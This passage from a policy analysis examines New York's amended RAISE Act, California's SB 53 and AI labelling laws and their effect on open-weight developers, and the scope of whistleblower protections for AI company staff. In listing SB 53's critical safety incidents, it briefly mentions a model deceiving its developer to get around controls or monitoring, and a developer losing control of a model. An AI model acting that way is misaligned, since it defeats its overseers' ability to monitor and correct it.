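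For a few months, the signed law therefore differed from the one the governor had announced. JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes, pointed out that the signed text still had penalties of $10 million and $30 million, while the governor's office had announced $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million. *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026), from the legal database Counsel Stack, gives 19 March 2026 as the date the signed text would take effect. Hochul did not sign the amendment until 27 March, so the release ban appears to have been law for eight days. By then both chambers had passed its replacement, and there was little reason to enforce it.

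The amendment replaced the whole article. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) contains no ban on releasing models and no special test for harm done by third parties, and it drops the separate rule on distilled models, which the Alliance had attacked. Its definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer match California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

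New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but shortened the list of incidents. Unauthorised use of a model no longer counts by itself, and unauthorised access to weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. This removes most of the Alliance's objection about strangers misusing downloaded copies. The new law has no whistleblower section.

Some of the additions go further than SB 53. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This requirement to file first resembles a licence, but it is a registration duty because the Act does not let the office refuse a company because its model is dangerous.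 An open developer can meet it as easily as a closed one.

The penalty for failing to file is less carefully written. It applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define, without a current statement. Read alone, the clause could cover a start-up that runs someone else's open model on its own machines. But only large frontier developers have to file, so a court would probably limit the penalty to them.

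The office may also write rules that require further reports or publications. In 2024 Mozilla and its co-signers objected to an agency with the power to widen SB 1047's scope. New York's office has no express power to change the thresholds, but it could add to the paperwork that the Alliance dislikes.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the date still listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* on 10 November 2026. From then on, New York and California will have nearly the same disclosure rules for the largest developers, but New York will set a shorter deadline and require them to register.

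### Did the opponents soften?

The letters, the Alliance's campaign page and the American Innovators Network's ads all came before the governor's rewrite, so we can't tell from them whether removing the release ban satisfied the opponents. The response to earlier cuts gives some indication. By 9 June legislators had removed the audits, the ban on waivers and the fines tied to spending on computing, which were among the main complaints in the letters of May and early June, but Chamber of Progress and NetChoice still asked Hochul for a veto.

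In its letter to her, Chamber of Progress wrote that the legislation lacked a clear policy rationale, a concrete public benefit and any demonstrated urgency. The May letter contained nearly the same objection. Amendments cannot resolve it, because it applies to any law on frontier models. Chamber of Progress then also opposed SB 53, as did the Business Software Alliance. CCIA was a little more flexible. It asked New York to hold the RAISE Act without a vote, but in California it thanked Wiener for his amendments and opposed SB 53 unless he made more.

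The Alliance's remaining complaints all apply to the amended law. New York still requires a published safety framework and uses 10^26 operations as its threshold, but no longer pairs it with a minimum training cost. California's SB 53 has the same requirement and threshold, and the Alliance did not register against it. The Alliance probably disliked both provisions in both states, but it campaigned only in New York, where the bill could also have stopped a company from publishing its weights.

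## Which disclosure duties can an open developer meet, and which bring opposition back?

A disclosure law that makes open developers responsible for what other people do with their copies can cause trouble for them, even without a release ban like the one New York's legislature first passed. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, required developers to label AI-generated images, video and audio, and to revoke the licence of anyone who disabled the labelling. In 2026 GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, none of which appears on the register for SB 53, publicly asked legislators to change the revocation clause.

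### The developer's conduct and its users' conduct

A developer can publish a safety framework, document its model and report known incidents using only what it already knows, no matter how many people have downloaded the model.

Other duties assume that the developer keeps some control over its users. An open developer required to track every copy of its model could make people log in before downloading, but its list would soon be incomplete because those people can pass the files on and other websites can mirror them. A duty to enforce licence terms has the same problem. The common open licences also let people change a model however they like, so someone who removes a safeguard has usually broken no term. A duty to recall the model is harder still to meet, because ending a person's legal permission to use a file doesn't delete their copy.

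In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, a Tech Policy Press article, Slater (2026) argues that obligations should follow an actor's "actual knowledge and control". He objects to rules that assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens to it afterwards, but he doesn't think open projects should be exempt from regulation.

Open developers that sell commercial licences have those customers' names and can write to them. A law can therefore reasonably require more of a developer regarding known customers than anonymous downloaders, and California's legislators eventually made that distinction.

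### California's labelling law

Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, passed in 2024, created the AI Transparency Act. The act applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. They had to put a latent disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems made. This is a label that people can't see but software can read, and it gives the provider's name, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers also had to offer a free tool for checking whether their system had made a given file.

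Under California's SB 942, a provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee by contract to keep the labelling working. If the provider learned that a licensee had modified the system so it could no longer label its output, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to the California Legislature's text of the bill. The licensee then had to stop using the system. TechInformed puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

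A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply by closing an account, but someone who has downloaded an image model can delete the code that writes the label, usually without the publisher finding out.

Becker wrote SB 1000 in 2026 to fix the law before it took effect at the start of August. Early drafts were stricter on developers. The 26 March version cut the time for revoking a licence to 48 hours and removed the million-user threshold, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026). On 9 June Becker amended the bill to allow 72 hours, limit the duty to an "identifiable" licensee, and state that a provider need not monitor or investigate how licensees use its system.

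The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) listed no opponents a week later. TechNet, one of the trade associations that had opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, registered as "support if amended". It complained that the bill still made model developers police downstream compliance, and asked legislators to put the duty directly on licensees.

### The dispute over revoking licences

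Later in June GitHub announced that it had joined Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, Hugging Face and Mozilla Corporation in a letter asking for amendments. The four companies said that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, because people who build on a project need to know that its author can't withdraw permission later. A law ordering developers to revoke licences would conflict with that. They also argued that revocation was unnecessary, since the law already covered anyone who modified and deployed a system. As an alternative they proposed the approach of the European Union's code of practice on AI transparency. By GitHub's account, an open developer does enough under that code if its documentation tells downstream users about good practice.

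The companies asked for a change to one clause and said they wanted to keep the law's purpose, so their position was conditional. They also had other interests in the law. The California Legislature's text of AB 853, a 2025 amendment, defines a "GenAI hosting platform" as a website that offers the code or weights of generative AI systems for download. From January 2027, such a site may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't label its output. The definition covers both Hugging Face and GitHub, though GitHub's post is only about licences.

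The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects and enforces their licences, took the other side. It called the law good on balance and suggested that the companies disliked it because it made work for them. It also wrote a template for people to send to their senators, the Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*. The template makes three claims:

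- None of the companies releases an "end-to-end" generative AI system under an open-source licence.
- The labelling rules do not contradict any open-source licence.
- The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known licence that requires modified versions to stay free, already provides for laws of this kind.

The claim about the companies' own releases depends on the words "end-to-end". Companies publish weights under standard open licences, but seldom with the training data and code, so whether they release open-source AI depends on how the term is defined, which is still unsettled. The claim about the GPL is correct but doesn't help open developers much, because the clauses that the Conservancy cites require a distributor who cannot obey both the licence and the law to stop distributing. The licence would remain valid, but the model would disappear from public sites, which is presumably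 what the companies wanted to avoid.

An unnamed commenter on the Software Freedom Conservancy's social media post gave a better answer. Every open-source licence allows modification, so a user who modifies a system hasn't breached the licence, and a developer who terminated it would be the one in breach. This seems right about the 2024 law. The June draft avoided the problem by making developers include the labelling requirement and a power to terminate in their licences. But developers would then have had to give up standard licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which don't contain such terms.

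After June, the clause would rarely have applied to open developers, because they seldom know who has modified their models. By then the coalition mostly objected to what its members would have to write in their licences. That still matters to companies whose business relies on standard licences, but it is a smaller problem than having to track down strangers who have modified their models.

WITNESS (2026), an international group that helps people record and verify video evidence, wrote to Becker in August in support of the bill. It sided with the Conservancy and defended licence termination as a necessary tool. It asked for one amendment, to the list of minor edits, such as cropping, that need no label. Two nonprofits therefore accepted the clause and four companies, one of them owned by a nonprofit foundation, objected to it, so neither side speaks for everyone who cares about open source.

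### The law as amended

Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure. A provider must tell licensees about their obligations when it licenses a system. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it must terminate the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, including any copies, and must report back to the provider. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General. The provider still has no duty to monitor anyone.

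An open developer can therefore comply by sending an email, without giving up its perpetual licence. The law itself orders the licensee to stop, so the licence doesn't need to include that order. This is most of what the coalition asked for, though its European model would have required only a general notice in the documentation and no reports to the state.

Supporters of the law also cited Europe. In the California Senate press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of a working group on the European code say its marking and detection rules align with California's. That doesn't settle who was right about licences, because the label can be the same in both places while the publisher's duties towards users differ.

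SB 1000 also made the law much broader by removing the million-user threshold (National Law Review, *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws*, 2026). On the law's plain wording, a student who publishes an image generator for Californians to use is now a covered provider, though the student can point users to someone else's checking tool instead of building one.

The labelling standard is a bigger problem for open developers. The label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and nobody can promise that about a system whose code and weights are on other people's machines. The law requires labels only "to the extent technically feasible", which may excuse open developers. If a court decided it didn't, they could comply only by keeping their image models private, so the labelling rule would restrict release. GitHub mentions neither the threshold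 nor this standard in its post.

### Four developers under three laws

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mostly avoid such problems, because their duties concern what the developer itself does and knows. The table applies both laws to four hypothetical developers. The last column shows what each would have to do under the AI Transparency Act if it also published an image generator.

| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | AI Transparency Act |
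|---|---|---|---|
| Open lab that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; full transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Nearly the same, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration and a share of the new office's costs | Labels, a checking tool and notices to licensees |
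| Open lab above the same compute threshold with revenue of $200 million | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | Probably the same basic report, with incident reports within 72 hours; no registration | The same |
| Company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model | Nothing, on the natural reading | Nothing, on the natural reading | The same, if the public can use its version |
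| University with a model well below 10^26 operations | Nothing | Nothing | The same |

The large lab does most of its work before release, when it tests the model and writes a report to post with the weights. It doesn't have to find out whether someone later removes the safeguards, but it must report any critical safety incident it discovers. It must also follow its own published framework, so it should be careful what it promises. For example, it couldn't keep a promise to withdraw a dangerous model, as a closed company could.

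The lab with $200 million in revenue has lighter duties only while its owners are small too, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates. If a company with $400 million in revenue took control of the lab, their combined $600 million would make the lab a large developer in the next calendar year. New York's duties for a lab of this size are less certain, but Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two laws found the transparency reports identical, which suggests that the lab would have to publish the basic report there too.

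A company that fine-tunes a frontier model has no duties under either frontier law, even if it is very rich or its changes make the model more dangerous. The original developer may have no duties for the modified version either, since it can't report what it hasn't discovered. Critics in 2024 wanted the law to stop holding developers responsible for what strangers do with their models. The two frontier laws now do this mostly by holding nobody responsible, though negligence and criminal law still apply to the company that fine-tunes the model.

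The threshold protects the university. Stanford has roughly 300 specialised AI chips. If each performed 10^15 operations per second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. An academic exemption would matter only to a university that rented a lot of computing power or had a very large share in a joint project. Under the AI Transparency Act, by contrast, a university is in the same position as the large lab as soon as it publishes an image generator.

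### A disclosure that developers can't make

Some disclosure duties draw opposition even though they concern only the developer's own work. California's AB 412 would make AI developers identify and disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2025) said in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* that the bill threatened small developers in the name of transparency, and welcomed its one-year delay. When legislators took it up again, Mullin (2026) called it practically impossible to comply with in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*.

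The EFF's reasons resemble the arguments against licensing. In *Despite Changes, A.B. 412 Still Harms Small Developers* (2025), the EFF predicts that large companies would hire lawyers and compliance staff, while small developers would shut down, sell their businesses or never start. The bill also covered works that owners had preregistered with the copyright authorities before release, so developers would have had more material to track.

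A developer knows what safety tests it ran, but it often doesn't know who owns the text and pictures it collected from the web, since copyright usually arises without registration and no complete list of protected works exists. This probably explains much of the difference in the EFF's responses to AB 412 and SB 53. But SB 53 also leaves out small developers, whom the EFF was trying to protect, so we can't tell from these two bills how the EFF would respond to an easy disclosure duty that applied to everyone.

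### What an open-source exemption leaves unsolved

Legislators could exempt open-source projects, as California did in 2026 in a law about age checks. The EFF's response shows how much an exemption satisfies a digital-rights group.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which Newsom signed in 2025, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $7,500 per affected child, according to the EFF. Legislators seem to have had Apple, Google and Microsoft in mind, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, the main open-source operating system, and most open-source systems have no central accounts. One project responded by blocking all users in California.

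AB 1856, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, was supposed to clean up this law, but it also extended the age signals to web browsers and websites. EFF opposed the bill in a letter of 11 May, *A.B. 1856* (2026), arguing that age gates harm everyone's speech, privacy and anonymity and, separately, that this version would be an "existential threat" to open-source developers.

Before the Assembly voted on 28 May, Wicks's bill was amended to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. The EFF called this a "definite win" for open-source developers but still opposed the bill because it would have required browsers and websites to ask all their users for their ages. The Senate's privacy committee then removed browsers and websites from the bill. On 15 July, Alajaji (2026) withdrew the EFF's opposition in *A.B.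 1856*, a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee. She did not support the bill, and repeated that the EFF considered the underlying law unconstitutional.

Both chambers passed the final bill in late August without a vote against it, according to Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*. Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026) reports that Newsom signed it. Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* adds that the bill forbids anyone to request an age signal unless a law requires it. It is still unclear how the exemption applies to mixed products, such as the gaming system SteamOS, which combines open-source components with a proprietary program.

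The EFF would probably treat an AI law in the same way, opposing a disclosure law that collected information about users even if it exempted open developers. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, the EFF objected to making computing companies keep customer records, and an exemption for open models would not have addressed that objection.

An exemption based on the licence would also work badly for frontier AI. A small Linux project and a company with billions in revenue can use the same licence, so an exemption that protects volunteers would also free the richest open lab from publishing its safety tests. SB 53 has no such exemption, and the open-source nonprofits did not formally request one.

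### Wording that reduced opposition

SB 1000 and AB 1856 are better evidence of what critics will tolerate than SB 53's register, because critics of both bills gave their reasons while the text was changing. The EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 within weeks of a specific deletion and named that deletion as a reason. SB 1000 is weaker evidence than AB 1856. GitHub's coalition got most of its amendment, but that doesn't show that its members were content with the whole law.

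Several small choices of wording do much to make these duties workable for open developers. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it, and SB 1000 applies only when the provider "knows" about an identifiable licensee. The no-monitoring clause is just as important, because without it a regulator could argue that the provider should have known. SB 53 also lets developers reuse their existing system cards.

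Putting duties on the person who makes the change also helped. Under SB 1000, a licensee who disables the labels must repair the system or stop using it, as TechNet had asked in June. A publisher can comply by passing on a message. This makes the law easier to accept but harder to enforce against anonymous users, because the state has to find the licensee first.

Personal data needs separate rules, because changing developers' duties doesn't address it. SB 1000 bars providers from demanding more personal information from users than compliance requires, and it limits what the checking tool may reveal about people. The EFF wasn't listed among the bill's supporters or opponents in June, so we don't know whether these limits satisfied it. The limits do avoid the identity checks that the EFF attacked in SB 1047 and AB 1856.

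High thresholds may matter less to the organised critics than to the small developers they defend. The coalition's public case against SB 1000 was about licences, even though the bill would extend the law from very large services to anyone with a public image generator. Companies the size of GitHub gain little from a threshold, and the people who would have gained most were not in the coalition.

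## What do whistleblower protections for AI company employees cover?

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 rely on companies to describe their own safety work honestly. Outsiders can test a model once its weights are public, but they can't see a test result that the company left out of its report. Often only an employee can reveal it, and few will if they could lose their jobs for it.

### Dangers that break no law

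Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to punish employees for reporting something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. Employees can report it to a government agency or to someone in the company who can deal with it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the section doesn't cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

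Both gaps matter in AI. Companies often hire contractors to test their models, and a release can be dangerous without being illegal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted an example from Governor Newsom's Working Group, in which a company releases a model without following its own safety policy. Before SB 53, an employee who reported this might have had no protection, because a company's policy is not a law.

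Contracts could also stop employees from speaking out. In September 2024, William Saunders, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that February, told a Senate hearing that departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company would lose all their equity. The San Francisco Public Press reported that he also said the agreement forbade them to tell anyone they had signed it. OpenAI had dropped these terms in May 2024, after journalists reported them.

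In June 2024 Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 meets some of these requests, but it doesn't protect anyone who goes public.

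### Whom SB 53 protects

In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, whose models were large enough for SB 53's whistleblower section to apply. There may have been others, since companies seldom publish how much computing they use.

The section protects only "covered employees", whom it defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. FindLaw's copy of the definitions lists four kinds of incident:

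- Someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

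The first item includes loss of property, which is missing from the definition that developers use when they report incidents to the state. This difference could widen the group of protected employees. LawAI argues that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights, so a court could count a large share of a laboratory's staff as covered. A court could instead limit coverage to the safety team, or to only those members who work on catastrophic risks. Until a court rules, employees outside the safety team can't be sure they are protected.

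### What they can report, and to whom

Covered employees can report that the developer has broken SB 53's disclosure rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but they don't have to prove it.

The limits come mainly from the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. LawAI notes that, read literally, the section doesn't protect someone who warns that a model could kill 49 people, or hundreds in separate incidents. The definition also excludes most cyberattacks that a person directs. To be protected, an employee who found that an open-weight model made hackers much more dangerous would also have to show that the model could run attacks by itself or escape control.

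According to FindLaw's copy of the section, covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It is unclear whether members of Congress count as a federal authority, but journalists and outside researchers do not.

Employees covered by SB 53 may use the Attorney General's existing hotline. According to the Assembly committee's summary of existing law, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law. LawAI's complaint that SB 53 doesn't require the authorities to keep a whistleblower's identity secret is therefore too pessimistic.

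Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. But few people may be able to use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote a report. If only ten people knew about a test result, anonymity would give little protection to the one who complained about it.

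An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under the section if the company fired them.

### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Judges can order temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

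Lawyers disagree about whether the employee can also get damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note, advises employers that covered employees can sue for any harm suffered. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and expects lawsuits over what relief is available. The section doesn't mention damages but preserves remedies under other laws. California courts already award damages to people whose employers fired them for reasons that violate public policy, so a fired whistleblower could probably recover some money, though perhaps only after a long legal dispute.

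The state's fines for retaliating against whistleblowers are small. Greenberg Traurig says the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but that penalty is for failures such as not publishing a report or not following a framework, and the committee's description of it doesn't include retaliation. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000, which would not deter a company with $500 million in revenue, and the threat of a lawsuit is a better deterrent.

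### What the last amendments removed

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected many more people. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed in April covered employees in general at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. The bill later covered contractors too, but on 5 September legislators removed them and limited the protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this left auditors and outside red-teamers unprotected. The Working Group had recommended covering contractors.

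Legislators also narrowed what people could report. The April version covered the risk of any cyberattack that could cause enough harm, whether or not a person directed it. The final law is broader on one point, because it covers dangers that threaten more than 50 people, while the April version required more than 100.

### Three people with the same information

Suppose a California company with $1 billion in revenue is about to publish the weights of a frontier model. Three people have seen an internal test result suggesting that the model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company's safety framework allows the release anyway, so publishing the weights breaks no law.

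The risk evaluator ran the test as part of her job, so she is a covered employee. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is a catastrophic risk and she has good evidence of it, so SB 53 protects her if she tells the Attorney General, but not if she tells a newspaper.

The engineer works on the company's search feature and read the result in a shared document. On the narrow reading of "covered employee", SB 53 doesn't protect him when he reports the danger. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect him either, because the company hasn't broken the law.

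His position would change if the company had promised in its framework to hold back models with this capability. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so releasing the model would be illegal, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported it. It would also protect him if he reported a misleading statement about the test. These disclosure rules seem to me the most useful part of SB 53 for ordinary employees, more so than its whistleblower section, although employees have less to report if their company's framework is vague.

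The red-teamer is a freelancer the company hired for the test. As a contractor, she has no protection under SB 53's whistleblower section or section 1102.5, even if the company has broken the law. She could argue in court that she is an employee. California generally presumes that a worker is one unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business, and testing AI models is part of an AI company's usual business. But she would have to speak up before knowing whether a court would agree. If she worked for a separate testing firm, section 1102.5 might protect her from that firm, but not from the AI company cancelling the firm's contract.

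The table shows how each would fare, and adds New York's general whistleblower law for comparison.

| Person | Reports the danger in California, no law broken | Reports a breach of SB 53 in California | Reports the danger in New York, no law broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer on another team | Probably not protected | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected |
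| Freelance red-teamer | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee | Protected |

An evaluator has to report concerns about an open-weight model before its release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. SB 53 protects her from punishment if she does, but gives the state little power to act on her report. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken the law. The company could therefore release the model while officials were still reading her report.

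### New York

New York protects AI company whistleblowers through its general labour law, although the RAISE Act originally had its own whistleblower section. In the State Senate's version of 3 June 2025, that section protected employees, corporate officers, and any contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could report an unreasonable or substantial risk of such harm to the company or the Attorney General, even if the company was complying with the law.

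The whistleblower section of New York's RAISE Act is missing from the version that the Senate printed on 9 June 2025, three days before both houses passed the bill, according to Plural Policy's dates. In September, staff of a California Assembly committee wrote that the act protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Their footnote links to an earlier version that had the section, which explains the mistake. The replacement that Governor Hochul signed in 2026 has no whistleblower section either.

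Assemblymember Bores, the bill's sponsor, said his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct (MultiState, *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*). He was mostly right. Until a 2021 reform, private employees in New York had to show that their employer had broken a law and created a danger by doing so (Vote Smart, *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation*). Now they can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer broke no law. The deleted section required a danger to 100 people, but LawAI notes that under the Labor Law significant harm to one person can be enough. The law also covers individual independent contractors.

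New York lost some protections when legislators cut the section. The deleted text covered unpaid advisers and firms that assessed risk for a developer, and the state's general whistleblower law covers neither. The general law also normally expects employees to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. It does little for people who work in California, where many of the leading laboratories are.

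### The federal bill and the European directive

A federal law could protect AI whistleblowers in every state. In May 2025, Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was asking people to write to Congress in favour of such a law. That month Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with co-sponsors from both parties.

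The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report problems to a regulator, to Congress or inside the company. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no computing threshold or minimum number of deaths, so it would cover evaluators, engineers and freelance red-teamers.

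Its remedies are also stronger than SB 53's. Whistleblowers would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if it didn't decide within 180 days. They could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay plus damages. Companies could not use contracts to make people give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration.

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of December 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

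The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers even more people. It protects employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, as well as relatives the employer could punish. LawAI regrets that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, because in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI. Under the directive, whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act on a report in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

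Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Like section 1102.5, the directive is about breaches of law, but the AI Act narrows the gap this leaves by requiring developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its exemptions for open-source models don't remove this duty. Releasing a very dangerous model without addressing the danger could therefore be illegal in Europe, and someone who reported it would be reporting a breach. The outside red-teamer would probably be better off in Europe than in California, although each member state applies the directive through its own legislation.

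### Is SB 53's protection an illusion?

The San Francisco Public Press called SB 53 the clear outlier compared with federal aviation, car and railway laws, which protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards. It argued that SB 53 misleadingly appears to offer broad protection but leaves out most people who work for AI companies. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which registered support for the bill, told the newsroom that people would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough.

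SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger that hasn't yet hurt anybody, as Senator Wiener told the newsroom. The newsroom also reported, wrongly, that the law mostly protects people only after someone has died or been injured. It mistook the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened, for a list of what employees can report. That list determines which employees the law covers.

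Rosenberg's point about the crystal ball is partly right, because even an expert may struggle to judge whether a new kind of failure could injure 60 people or 6, and an employee who isn't sure may say nothing. But employees need only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, so they don't have to prove how many people would die. New York's law doesn't require employees to make that judgment about numbers.

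The public examples support the critics more than the text of the law does. Saunders worked on a safety team at OpenAI, so SB 53 would probably have covered him. But his worry that the company was pursuing advanced AI too aggressively might not have been concrete enough to count as a specific danger. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after protesting the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had written a paper warning of AI's environmental effects. SB 53 wouldn't have protected that protest, because it wasn't about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the disclosure rules.

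SB 53 would also have only partly prevented OpenAI's exit agreements. The Public Press complains that the law doesn't mention the loss of equity. But a frontier developer may not make a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting to the authorities, and taking someone's shares because they reported would probably count as retaliation. It is less clear whether this protects former employees. An agreement that allowed reports to the Attorney General but banned public criticism would not breach the section.

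The protections cover safety staff who warn the authorities about a possible catastrophe, and they often help other employees when a company breaks its own framework. They do almost nothing for contractors.

There is little evidence yet of how the section works in practice. It took effect in January 2026, and no lawsuit under it had become widely known by December. Reports to the Attorney General are confidential, so employees may have made some that the public doesn't know about. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of covered employees' reports without naming the people or companies.

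## Who backs whistleblower protection, and who opposes it?

For its first few months in 2025, SB 53 contained no disclosure rules. When the California Senate's judiciary committee heard the bill on 8 April, it contained only protection for employees who reported dangers at the largest AI developers and the plan for the CalCompute cluster. Its reception that spring is the best evidence from California on how people respond to whistleblower rules without disclosure rules.

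### SB 53 before the disclosure rules

The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters and no opponents. Most supporters, such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, worked on AI safety or AI policy. Of the digital-rights and open-source groups that had wanted changes to SB 1047, only Oakland Privacy was on the list. In its analysis, the committee said it received no "timely" opposition, so a late letter would not have counted.

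The bill also passed its other committee hearings that spring, by 13–0 in the Governmental Organization Committee on 25 March, 13–0 in the Judiciary Committee and 6–0 in the Appropriations Committee on 23 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Republicans voted for it each time. The votes don't show who wrote to the committees, though, and the bill was easy to vote for because CalCompute still needed funding and the whistleblower rules applied to very few companies.

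CalCompute, the computing cluster in the bill, probably accounts for some of the goodwill. The committee's analysis quotes a Washington Post report that Meta wanted 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's natural language processing group had 68. The EFF, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had all welcomed the cluster in 2024. None of them was on the April list, although the bill then included the cluster and almost nothing they had attacked. Since their silence in April is hard to read as disapproval, their silence in September, when the bill had disclosure rules, is also hard to read as approval.

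CalCompute was one reason for Oakland Privacy's support. Tracy Rosenberg, its advocacy director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the group had also backed an early draft partly for its broad whistleblower provisions.

Opposition came later. The newsroom obtained letters to legislative committees in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower text. By July, the trade associations were complaining about the protection of contractors and also fighting the new disclosure rules.

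### A whistleblower bill without CalCompute

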